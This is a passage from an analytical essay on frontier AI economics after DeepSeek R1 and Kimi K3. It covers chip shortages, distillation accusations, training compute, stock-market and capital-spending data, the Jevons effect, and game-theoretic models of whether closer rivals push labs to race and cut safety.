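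Moonshot had come close to the frontier in capability, but within days of the launch it stopped taking new subscriptions because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand. Other labs will probably face the same problem, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Publishing the weights partly gets around this, because other companies can then host the model on their own chips. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, but many hosting companies have that much hardware, and open models have spread quickly through them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, the share of weekly tokens going to closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. The labs' closed-model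 volume still grew nearly 40-fold, because total volume grew more than a hundredfold.

OpenRouter attracts developers who can switch models easily, so its data is weak evidence about people who use ChatGPT or a bank with a long contract. Taboga argues that most customers buy a whole service, with software tools, support, and someone to hold responsible when it fails, and that published weights include none of these. Even on OpenRouter, customers in mid-2025 paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models when open ones cost $0.23. These advantages can weaken, though. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

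### Distillation as a cheap route for followers

Distillation lets a trailing lab train its model on the outputs of a leading lab's model, so the trailing lab can avoid much of the trial and error of finding out what good answers look like.

In late January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. OpenAI didn't publish the evidence. DeepSeek later said, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper, that the web pages used to train V3 had contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it hadn't included them on purpose. In his essay, Amodei took no position on the reports and accepted DeepSeek's account of its training for the sake of argument.

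Distillation is a poor explanation for R1's reasoning, even if it played a part in V3. OpenAI showed users o1's final answers but not the reasoning behind them, so DeepSeek had no direct way to copy that reasoning.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a much more specific accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, aimed at coding, the use of software tools, and multi-step reasoning. Kimi K3 later did best in the same areas. That is suggestive, but every lab was working on coding and agents in 2026, so K3 might well have been strong there anyway. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3. Taboga describes the claims as contested, no court has ruled on them, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

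If the numbers are right, the method was very cheap. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, at $15 per million tokens, the output price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all 16 million exchanges would have cost $1.2 million. They would have yielded 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. That is too little data to replace pretraining, but it could help a great deal in the later stages of training, where a small number of good examples can have a large effect.

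Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying works well on long tasks. A model trained to imitate a teacher sees only the situations the teacher got into. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it's in a situation that its training never covered, and it tends to make more. If the chance of departing from the teacher's path is ε at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of departing at least once in T steps is

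1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If the chance of a departure at each step, ε, is 1%, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 10 steps, 63% over 100 and more than 99% over 500. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised on its own mistakes and learned to recover from some of them, so one departure is less likely to make it fail the task.

This is a good argument against pure imitation, but a follower can distil first and then run its own reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek clearly knew how to do. The evidence on long tasks is mixed. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* cited a test by METR, a group that measures how long a task AI models can complete. It put Kimi K2 in November 2025 level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then over eight months old. That would fit a model that had copied answers without learning to recover. But Kimi K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test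 of long business projects that end in spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Either Moonshot relied little on copying or it found a way around this problem.

American labs have also made copying harder by hiding or summarising their models' reasoning, slowing down accounts that seem to be harvesting answers, and disrupting the proxy networks behind those accounts. Distillation lowers the cost of matching the leading model but does little to help a company surpass it, because the model being copied has to exist first.

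### How much computing the frontier now takes

In January 2025 Amodei expected American and Chinese labs to put their savings into multi-billion-dollar models. Almost two years later, his company, Anthropic, disclosed that its training runs had been smaller than outsiders thought. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some took far fewer, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose remarks appear in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish and Kaplan credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress.

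That ceiling is about 30 times the compute used to train V3. At V3's cost per operation, it would cost around $170 million, or about a ninth of what DeepSeek reportedly spent on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026. It is also less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A leader that tripled its budget each year, as in the example above, would have increased it 27-fold in that time. For many frontier models, then, the final training run has become a much lower barrier than Amodei expected. If outsiders have overestimated other American labs too, the followers in 2025 were less thrifty by comparison than they seemed.

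Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the word "most" allows for exceptions, so Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10²⁶. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ and that training had since become about three times as efficient, so matching that model would still take around 10²⁶. These figures are one commenter's guesses, but his reading of "most" is sound, and the exceptions may be the models that matter for being first.

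A cheaper final run also doesn't remove the cost of working out what to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes progress in AI software as a matter of having ideas and testing them, where the tests need chips. The post uses a simple formula:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

By this formula, a lab with the same labour as the leader but a tenth of the research computing would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace. To match that pace, it would need over six times the leader's labour. Labour here includes work done by AI, so a lab with the best models has an advantage in both labour and computing. The exponents are assumptions, so these figures are only rough.

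Poorer labs can make some discoveries more easily than others. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes ideas that take many operations to develop, often because researchers must train large models, from ideas that take few operations but a lot of hardware at once, such as a better way of splitting work between chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts innovations by whether they help at small scale. The transformer (the basic design of today's language models) and mixture of experts mostly help developers with a lot of computing power. Others, such as FlashAttention, a faster way for a model to relate the words in a text to one another, help even developers with very little. A follower can find improvements that work at small scale on its own, and it can adopt the others once somebody publishes them.

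Followers' costs probably fall so fast because matching an existing capability takes less computing each year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, suggested that the computing needed might fall 60-fold a year, compared with the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The discussion below the post gives good reasons to think 60-fold is too high. Newer models are more closely tuned to the benchmarks, and more of the test questions have leaked into their training data. Even a much lower rate would make last year's frontier affordable to a mid-sized company.

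It therefore became easier to catch up with the frontier, but mostly not to lead it. In January 2025 Amodei named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as companies that could train at the frontier, with Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as possible additions. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) wrote in November 2026 that the frontier was largely a contest among the first three. In China, by contrast, Gul counted dozens of companies making competitive models. One is Meituan, a food-delivery company that entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within the month LongCat was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, but price strongly affects usage there, and popularity doesn't show that a model is near the frontier.

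## What the stock market reaction showed

The cost of developing the most advanced AI models didn't fall in January 2025, but many investors traded as if something large had changed. A share price is roughly what investors think a company's future profits are worth today, so when many prices move at once, which ones rise and which fall is a clue to what investors now believe.

### Choosing the days to measure

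Researchers study a reaction like this by measuring price changes over a chosen set of days, called an event window. A short window can miss investors who react slowly, and a long one picks up unrelated news. The window is hard to choose for R1 because the crash came a week after its release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1 twice among its 29 model releases, once for 20 January and once for 27 January. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of online discussion, uses only the 27th, when public attention peaked.

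Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, measures the market reaction from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, a window that covers a single day of trading.

The differences between companies' share price movements are more informative than the size of the fall. A window chosen because prices moved in it is bound to contain a large movement. The fall also can't show that investors learned anything new that Monday, since R1 and V3's training cost were already public.

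### Who lost money

Taboga sets the R1 window beside the one after Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, the near-frontier Chinese model of July 2026.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
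| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no data | −35.1% |

Nvidia's 17% fall erased about $590 billion of its market value. Meta's shares rose, even though it develops its own AI models, which suggests investors had not decided that American AI companies in general were losing to China. A belief that AI will need less computing would explain both moves, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips and Meta, which buys enormous numbers of them, would spend less.

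The fall in power company shares is even better evidence. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported that by mid-afternoon on the 27th, Constellation Energy had lost 20% and Vistra more than a quarter. Texas Pacific Land, whose shares had more than doubled in 2024 on hopes of data centers in West Texas, was down over 11%. These companies don't compete with Chinese chatbots, but they would lose business if technology companies built fewer data centers.

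Alphabet fits this explanation less well. It also spends heavily on computing, yet it fell 4.2%, so some investors were probably worried about competition as well. And OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no listed shares, so the table shows nothing about how investors valued them in January 2025. The little evidence there is points the other way. In the week of the crash, as The Obsolete Newsletter noted in February 2025, the Japanese investor SoftBank was reportedly seeking to put up to $25 billion into OpenAI at a valuation approaching $300 billion, nearly double that of the previous October. (SoftBank had presumably started negotiating before the crash.)

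Even on the worst day, investors as a group didn't believe the most extreme version of the story, in which frontier models now needed a fiftieth of the computing and nobody would find a use for the spare chips. If they had been sure of that, Nvidia would have lost most of its value. Its 17% fall is about what would follow if investors saw a one-in-four chance of Nvidia losing two-thirds of its future profits. They also changed their minds quickly, and by the time The Obsolete Newsletter covered the episode, Nvidia's shares were down only 1% for the month. In March, *Markets caught in cross-currents* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), described the AI scare as one of a few "jitters" that had not derailed a mostly positive mood.

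### Removing the market's own movements

Taboga's figures are raw price changes. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, a preliminary paper, instead calculates abnormal returns:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the wider market

The expected return depends on how a company's shares usually move with the whole market, and on how small companies were performing against large ones and cheap shares against expensive ones. Zhao adds up the abnormal returns from 21 January, the first trading day after R1's release, to 28 January.

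Generative AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an abnormal return of −4.6%. Zhao then sorted other American companies by how often they had mentioned generative AI on calls with investors in 2023 and 2024. The companies that had mentioned it gained 1.2% relative to those that hadn't, or about $200 billion across 733 companies. The gain was larger for companies short of money and for those with secrets to protect, as one would expect if investors thought free, downloadable models would help them. The gain didn't reverse over the following month. Zhao repeated the test with mentions of tariffs in place of AI, and with the days before R1, and found no effect either time.

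This supports the idea that investors expected AI to become cheaper for its users. It doesn't separate fear of falling chip demand from fear of new competitors, because Zhao's −4.6% combines chip suppliers with AI developers. The window also includes the announcement of Stargate, which may have raised some suppliers' share prices and hidden part of their losses.

### The different pattern in July 2026

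After Kimi K3, the heaviest losses in Taboga's table were among other Chinese labs. Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model until K3, lost over a third of its value in two days of trading. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which develop AI models as part of much larger businesses, held up better, and none fell more than 1.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed on a stock market, but futures linked to them traded on cryptocurrency exchanges and fell 5.0% and 1.8% respectively. These markets can be small and odd, so their prices are less reliable than ordinary share prices.

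Taboga's explanation is that R1 changed what investors believed about the cost of making AI, while from K3, which Moonshot sold at close to frontier prices, they learned that there was one more strong supplier. This seems right, and it matters because the argument about racing depends on people having believed in more or closer rivals. That belief is easier to see in July's stock prices than in January's. Cheaper training does let more companies compete, but an investor could have sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 without thinking about rivals.

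Neither window isolates a cause, as Taboga warns. Companies were reporting earnings during both. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The falls aren't even an upper limit on the damage each model caused, because good news in the same days might have offset part of it. So the 5.8% fall in chip shares in July is nearly useless as evidence about K3. The gap between Zhipu and Alibaba is more useful, since a war or a revaluation of chip companies wouldn't obviously hurt one Chinese AI developer much more than the other.

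### What happened to chip demand

The investors who sold Nvidia predicted that cheaper models would reduce the need for computing. If they were right, later data should show that the biggest chip buyers cut their planned purchases.

Big tech companies raised their spending plans. The table shows their planned capital spending, which is mostly on data centers and the equipment inside them. The 2025 plans come from The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) and, for Meta, West Hawaii Today (2025). The 2026 plans come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

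| | Plan for 2025, as of February 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | over $100 billion | $220 billion |
| Microsoft | $80 billion | $170 billion |
| Alphabet | $75 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | up to $65 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $320 billion | $720–740 billion |

The same four companies had spent $246 billion in 2024. Their February 2025 plans show that DeepSeek didn't lead them to spend less, but not that it led them to spend more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had repeated the $80 billion figure in Davos before the crash, and Meta only reaffirmed an existing plan. GeekWire reported that Amazon intended to continue at the pace of the previous quarter, when it spent $26.3 billion. Alphabet's plan did surprise people, since Wall Street had expected about $58 billion, according to Deccan Herald.

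Actual spending then exceeded the plans. *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Alphabet's spending would double to nearly $185 billion in 2026, which implies roughly $92 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies together spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely for 2027. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI (Amazon's total includes warehouses), but Nvidia's sales also rose sharply. By Taboga's figures, they went from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Nvidia most recently reported quarterly sales of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers.

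SemiAnalysis, quoted in The Obsolete Newsletter, found that the price of renting an H100 had "exploded" after V3 came out and kept rising after R1.

Usage grew even faster than spending. Taboga's weekly estimates for OpenRouter show when the American labs lost their share of it:

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the top four US labs | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
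| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

At least on OpenRouter, the American labs lost almost none of their share to DeepSeek or anyone else in the year after R1. Nearly all of the fall in their share came in the first half of 2026, when several Chinese companies were selling strong open-weight models. R1 may have started that trend.

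The prediction of lower chip demand was therefore wrong. Selling Nvidia may still have been reasonable, since the sellers may only have thought that lower demand had become more likely.

### The Jevons effect

Several executives said they weren't worried because they expected more efficient AI to increase demand. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that when people learned to use a resource more efficiently, they tended to use more of it in total. Nadella named Jevons in a post on the day of the crash, and Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors that when a technology gets cheaper, companies build things they couldn't afford before and spend more overall.

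This happens only if demand is elastic enough, as Kahn pointed out that evening. Suppose that each AI task comes to need a fourth of the computing and that its price falls to a fourth as well. Total computing is the number of tasks times the computing per task. How many more tasks people want depends on the elasticity of demand, written e:

change in total computing = (efficiency gain)^(e − 1)

| Elasticity (e) | Number of tasks | Total computing |
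|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as many | half as much |
| 1 | 4 times as many | the same |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | twice as much |

If the price elasticity of demand for AI is below 1, better efficiency means fewer chips, and the investors who sold Nvidia are right. This could happen if people already had about as much AI as they wanted. Efficiency also reduces demand for chips if sellers keep the savings as profit instead of lowering prices, or if something other than price holds customers back, such as a lack of staff who know how to use the models.

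Demand for AI in 2025 was probably elastic. Kahn noted that high running costs had made it hard for businesses to find uses that paid for themselves. Zhao asked listed Chinese companies about DeepSeek through two websites where investors can question them. Of the 925 that answered, 23.2% had already deployed it and another 31.6% planned to. Price wasn't the only reason, because ChatGPT wasn't available in China. Companies with something to announce may also have been keener to answer.

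Taboga calls the growth in Nvidia's revenue "Jevons paradox in practice", but this goes slightly beyond the data. Chip demand rose while AI got cheaper, but it might have risen anyway, because models became much more useful over those 18 months. Reasoning models also give better answers when they use more computing on each question, and agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots. Showing a Jevons effect would require an estimate of how many chips Nvidia would have sold if models had improved just as much without getting cheaper. The sales figures do rule out the simpler fear that efficiency gains would outpace demand.

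### What share prices can't show about racing

Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so they don't show when a lab planned to release a model or how long it planned to spend on testing.

If anything, the January prices count slightly against the racing argument. An investor who expected DeepSeek to set off a race to build bigger models should have bought Nvidia, because the labs would need chips, but investors sold it. They may have expected a race that used less hardware, or they may not have been thinking about a race at all.

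People inside the labs also seem to have disagreed with the people selling shares. One researcher at a leading American company told The Obsolete Newsletter that DeepSeek's results were within the range expected from ordinary progress in algorithms. Another said, "I don't think anyone cares very much". Both were anonymous and had a reason to sound unimpressed, but they are closer than a fund manager to the decisions that matter for racing. If the labs did hurry, they may have been responding more to their investors' alarm than to their own.

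### Two routes from the market to the labs

Alarmed investors can push a company to release products sooner, because a new product is a visible response to fears that the company is falling behind. Alphabet and Microsoft faced this pressure in early February 2025. Each lost about $200 billion in value after reporting slower cloud growth than investors expected and steep increases in spending. Jim Tierney, a fund manager quoted in The Irish Times, said that enthusiasm for the big technology companies had given way to scepticism and "show me" situations.

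In the same results, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "building, testing, and launching products and models faster than ever", according to Thurrott's *Alphabet/Google Revenues Up 12 Percent to $96.47 Billion*. In his remarks to investors, which Google published, he also stressed how quickly it was shipping improvements. A worried company would be expected to say this to its shareholders, but technology companies also say it in good times, so it is weak evidence that DeepSeek changed anything. The remarks didn't calm investors, as Alphabet's shares fell 8% the next day.

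This pressure has probably grown since. The four big spenders' free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) found that borrowing pays for a rising share of the investment. A company that has to keep borrowing can't ignore nervous investors even for a while, as it could if it built data centers out of its own profits.

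Competition can also slow a lab by leaving it with less money. The Obsolete Newsletter expected DeepSeek to start a price war that would hurt companies like OpenAI most. If American labs had already found similar efficiencies, as Amodei's account implied, they would have to cut prices without a matching fall in costs. Suppose a lab charges $10 per million tokens and spends $2 to produce them. If a rival forces the price down to $4, the lab's margin falls from $8 to $2, and it must sell four times as many tokens to pay for the same research. Meta and Microsoft are safer, since they can put cheap AI into products they already sell.

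As of late 2026, there is little sign that the leading American labs as a group have run short of money in this way. Investors kept funding them, and their volume on OpenRouter kept growing, although token counts don't measure profit. Thin margins might not slow a lab for long anyway. A lab that can't fund research from sales has to go back to investors more often, and an impressive new model is one of the best ways to persuade them.

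## Why closer rivals can make labs race

Nervous investors and price wars would put pressure on a lab however safe its products were. The argument about racing depends on the more specific claim that more rivals, or closer ones, give a lab a reason to go faster and take less care. Economists and AI researchers have written simple mathematical models that can show what must be true for a closer rival to make a lab hurry. Only launch and testing records can show what any lab did in February 2025.

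### What makes competition a race

AI labs are in a race if the first to arrive wins a prize that later arrivals don't get, and a disaster caused by one lab would ruin the others too. Each lab then gets the whole benefit of going faster but bears only part of the danger. Two phone makers hurrying to launch before Christmas are competing, but they aren't in a race in this sense, because a company whose phone catches fire bears most of the losses itself.

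Neither condition held strongly in January 2025. Releasing a chatbot a few weeks early carried little risk of a catastrophe for the whole industry, and many developers could switch to a better model whenever one appeared. The theoretical models below are mostly about later, more powerful systems. They are relevant to the DeepSeek episode only if hurrying in 2025 also made those systems arrive sooner.

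### Armstrong's model of a race

Much of the later work builds on or argues with a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*. Its rules are simple:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
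- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The variable e measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The variable μ is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. If one of n teams trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting an equally careful rival win, is worth s × e. Against that, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

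s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both lower the level of safety that each team chooses.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1. At that value, a team with no skill that takes no precautions would tie with the most skilled team taking every precaution.

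| Enmity | Teams | Disaster risk, nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. At higher values of μ, there is an exception when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

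Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised the authors. The last column shows why knowledge can increase the risk. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and has chosen safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would be its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s, where e is enmity. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut corners and overtake. With enmity at 1, shrinking the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the risk of disaster from 60% to 80%.

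This is the clearest support for the claim that closer rivals cause racing, because only the distance between the teams has changed. But the effect depends entirely on the leader's distance from the team in second place, so a newcomer who takes third or fourth place makes no difference to the leader. In the week of the DeepSeek shock, a Google model was level with o1 on Chatbot Arena, so OpenAI's lead over its nearest rival was probably small even without DeepSeek.

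### Who cuts corners

In Armstrong's game, even the smallest lead in score guarantees a win, which is unrealistic. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) allows for luck and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to who wins. In this model, information about rivals can raise or lower the danger, because competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less.

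R1's effect on American labs therefore depended on what they had expected. It showed that a Chinese company was closer than many people had thought, which is dangerous because it can push labs to race. If the labs had been imagining something worse, such as a secret Chinese project ahead of everyone, the same news would have calmed them down.

A closer rival can even make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two countries that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. When the rivalry is moderate, or the country behind is not very capable, that country doesn't deploy the technology unless it catches up. When the rivalry is bitter and the country behind is fairly close, it deploys the technology despite the risk. A 2022 draft of the paper compares it to a runner who is slightly behind near the finish and can win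 only by cutting a corner. If the country catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, and the shared risk falls.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind also drove human players to develop unsafely. Each participant played a technology company against one anonymous competitor for at least five rounds and could develop safely or unsafely. Whoever had taken the most development steps at the end won. The direction of the effect is plausible, but I wouldn't read much into its size, because people playing an anonymous game have much less to lose than a lab does.

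### How much risk a racing lab accepts

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses a safety level once. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it, which is closer to the question labs face.

The model covers a future period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research continues at a steady rate, so a lab that moves more slowly knows more about safety by the time it reaches each new level. But it also stays at each level longer, which adds some danger. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them.

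Gan measures danger as a hazard, a rate per month that adds up over time. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols mean the following:

- V is the value of a month: the cumulative hazard that one more month would avoid if every lab took it.
- N is the number of labs.
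- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values a payoff that comes a month later. It is 0.25%, about 3% a year.
- κ is how much an early arrival helps. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ. At κ = 0.075, that is about 1.08.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Each lab has a stake, B, that it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also gets a prize, Π, so π = Π / (Π + NB).

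With three labs and a prize three times each lab's own stake, π is 3/(3 + 3), or 0.5. The hurdle is then 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month.

The same number follows from one lab's reasoning. If it waits a month alone, the industry avoids only a third of V, since the other two labs carry on. The lab loses 0.25% through the delay and another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. So it waits only if a third of V is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least 8.25%. If all three labs waited together, they would avoid the whole of V and one of them would still win the prize, so they should wait whenever V is more than 0.25%, and the hurdle for a lab deciding alone is 33 times as high.

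| Labs | π | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These inputs are assumptions about a scenario, and nobody has measured them. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the size of the prize, then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing on research. Because Gan built racing into the model, it can't be evidence that labs race, but it does show how strong their motives would have to be. Impatience and the shared danger account for only 0.75% of the 8.3%, so the contest for the prize has to account for the rest.

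The result is also sensitive to the assumed risk of catastrophe. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance instead of 75%, and the other inputs are refitted, the hurdle falls to 1.7% a month. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three labs settle on spending half their computing on research.

The results depend heavily on κ, which measures how decisive an early arrival is. If κ were half its assumed value, three labs would devote 8% of their computing to research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If κ were doubled, they would devote 95%, the most the model allows. κ is smaller when customers can easily switch to a better AI model later, and the rapid switching on OpenRouter suggests that at least some do.

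### Whether one more lab makes the others hurry

The hurdle rises with each added lab partly because of how Gan counts danger. In the main version, the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, so with more labs, each bears a smaller share and cares less about it. It is at least as natural to assume that each new lab adds danger of its own. DeepSeek, for example, trained its own model on its own chips, which did not make other labs' models safer.

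Gan's variant for that case fixes each lab's danger at a third of the total that three labs produce. The hurdles below follow from the two formulas, with the same κ, r and prize.

| Labs | Total danger fixed | Danger per lab fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 14.0% | 7.0% |

In the variant, the hurdle peaks at three labs and then falls, because each lab's chance at the prize gets smaller. A new rival therefore doesn't necessarily make labs speed up. The overall chance of catastrophe still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five, because something can go wrong at more labs.

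DeepSeek was the sixth lab, counting all five incumbents. In the variant, a sixth lab makes the others slightly more willing to wait. In the main version, it raises the hurdle, but four labs are already spending the maximum on research, so they can't speed up. One more competitor is therefore a weak reason to expect more racing in 2025. A stronger reason would be that a rival turned out to be closer than the leader had thought.

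### Finding out that a rival is closer

Gan's contest formula can show roughly how much that discovery matters. The following is only an illustration, since his labs start level and choose their pace once, while here a leader with a single rival learns something new along the way. If the leader is ahead by m months, its odds of winning are

odds = e^(κm)

and if its chance of winning is p, arriving a month sooner adds about κ × p × (1 − p) to that chance.

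| Leader's head start | Odds of winning | Chance of winning | Added by arriving a month sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6.0 | 86% | 0.9 points |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 71% | 1.5 points |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 61% | 1.8 points |
| none | 1.0 | 50% | 1.9 points |

Suppose a leading lab believed DeepSeek was 12 months behind, then learned that the gap was six months, as Epoch AI estimated. Its odds would fall from about 2.5 to about 1.6, and its gain from each month of extra speed would rise by about 16%. If it had believed the gap was two years and learned that it was one, that gain would rise by nearly 70%. On this formula, such news changes a lab's incentive most when the rival had seemed far behind, and little when the rival had already seemed close.

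The leader's willingness to take risks grows by somewhat more than 16%, since it also has less to lose. With a prize three times its stake, the leader would accept about 2.1% extra hazard from its own work to arrive a month sooner, up from about 1.7%. The trailing lab would accept about 2.7% in both cases. It therefore has the stronger motive to take risks, as in the experiment, but catching up barely changes that motive.

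None of this shows that any lab made such a calculation. The starting belief of 12 months is made up, and the researchers who told The Obsolete Newsletter that DeepSeek's results were within the expected range would have had no reason to revise their beliefs.

### Why open publication could remove the incentive

DeepSeek's release could also ease the pressure to race, because the company gave its model away. In Gan's model, the race ends if every lab publishes its findings about capability at once. All the labs then work from the same frontier, so speed no longer improves any lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research also advances every other lab and increases the danger, so each lab weighs the whole danger against its own impatience. The hurdle drops from 8.3% to 0.25%, the level the labs would choose together.

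Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of this. Labs publish late, which gives them a head start, and they keep some research to themselves. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

R1 partly fits the ideal, because DeepSeek let anybody build on the model and described its training. But DeepSeek released a finished model rather than a running account of its research. It was also itself a foreign rival to the American labs.

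The biggest difference is that OpenAI, which was ahead, didn't do the same. When only a lab behind the frontier publishes, the leaders keep whatever lead they have, while other followers can move up. That might increase the pressure on the leaders by turning some distant rivals into closer ones. The Chinese companies that caught up with R1 in 2025 may be an example, though it's hard to know how much DeepSeek's paper helped them.

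### What rivals can see of each other

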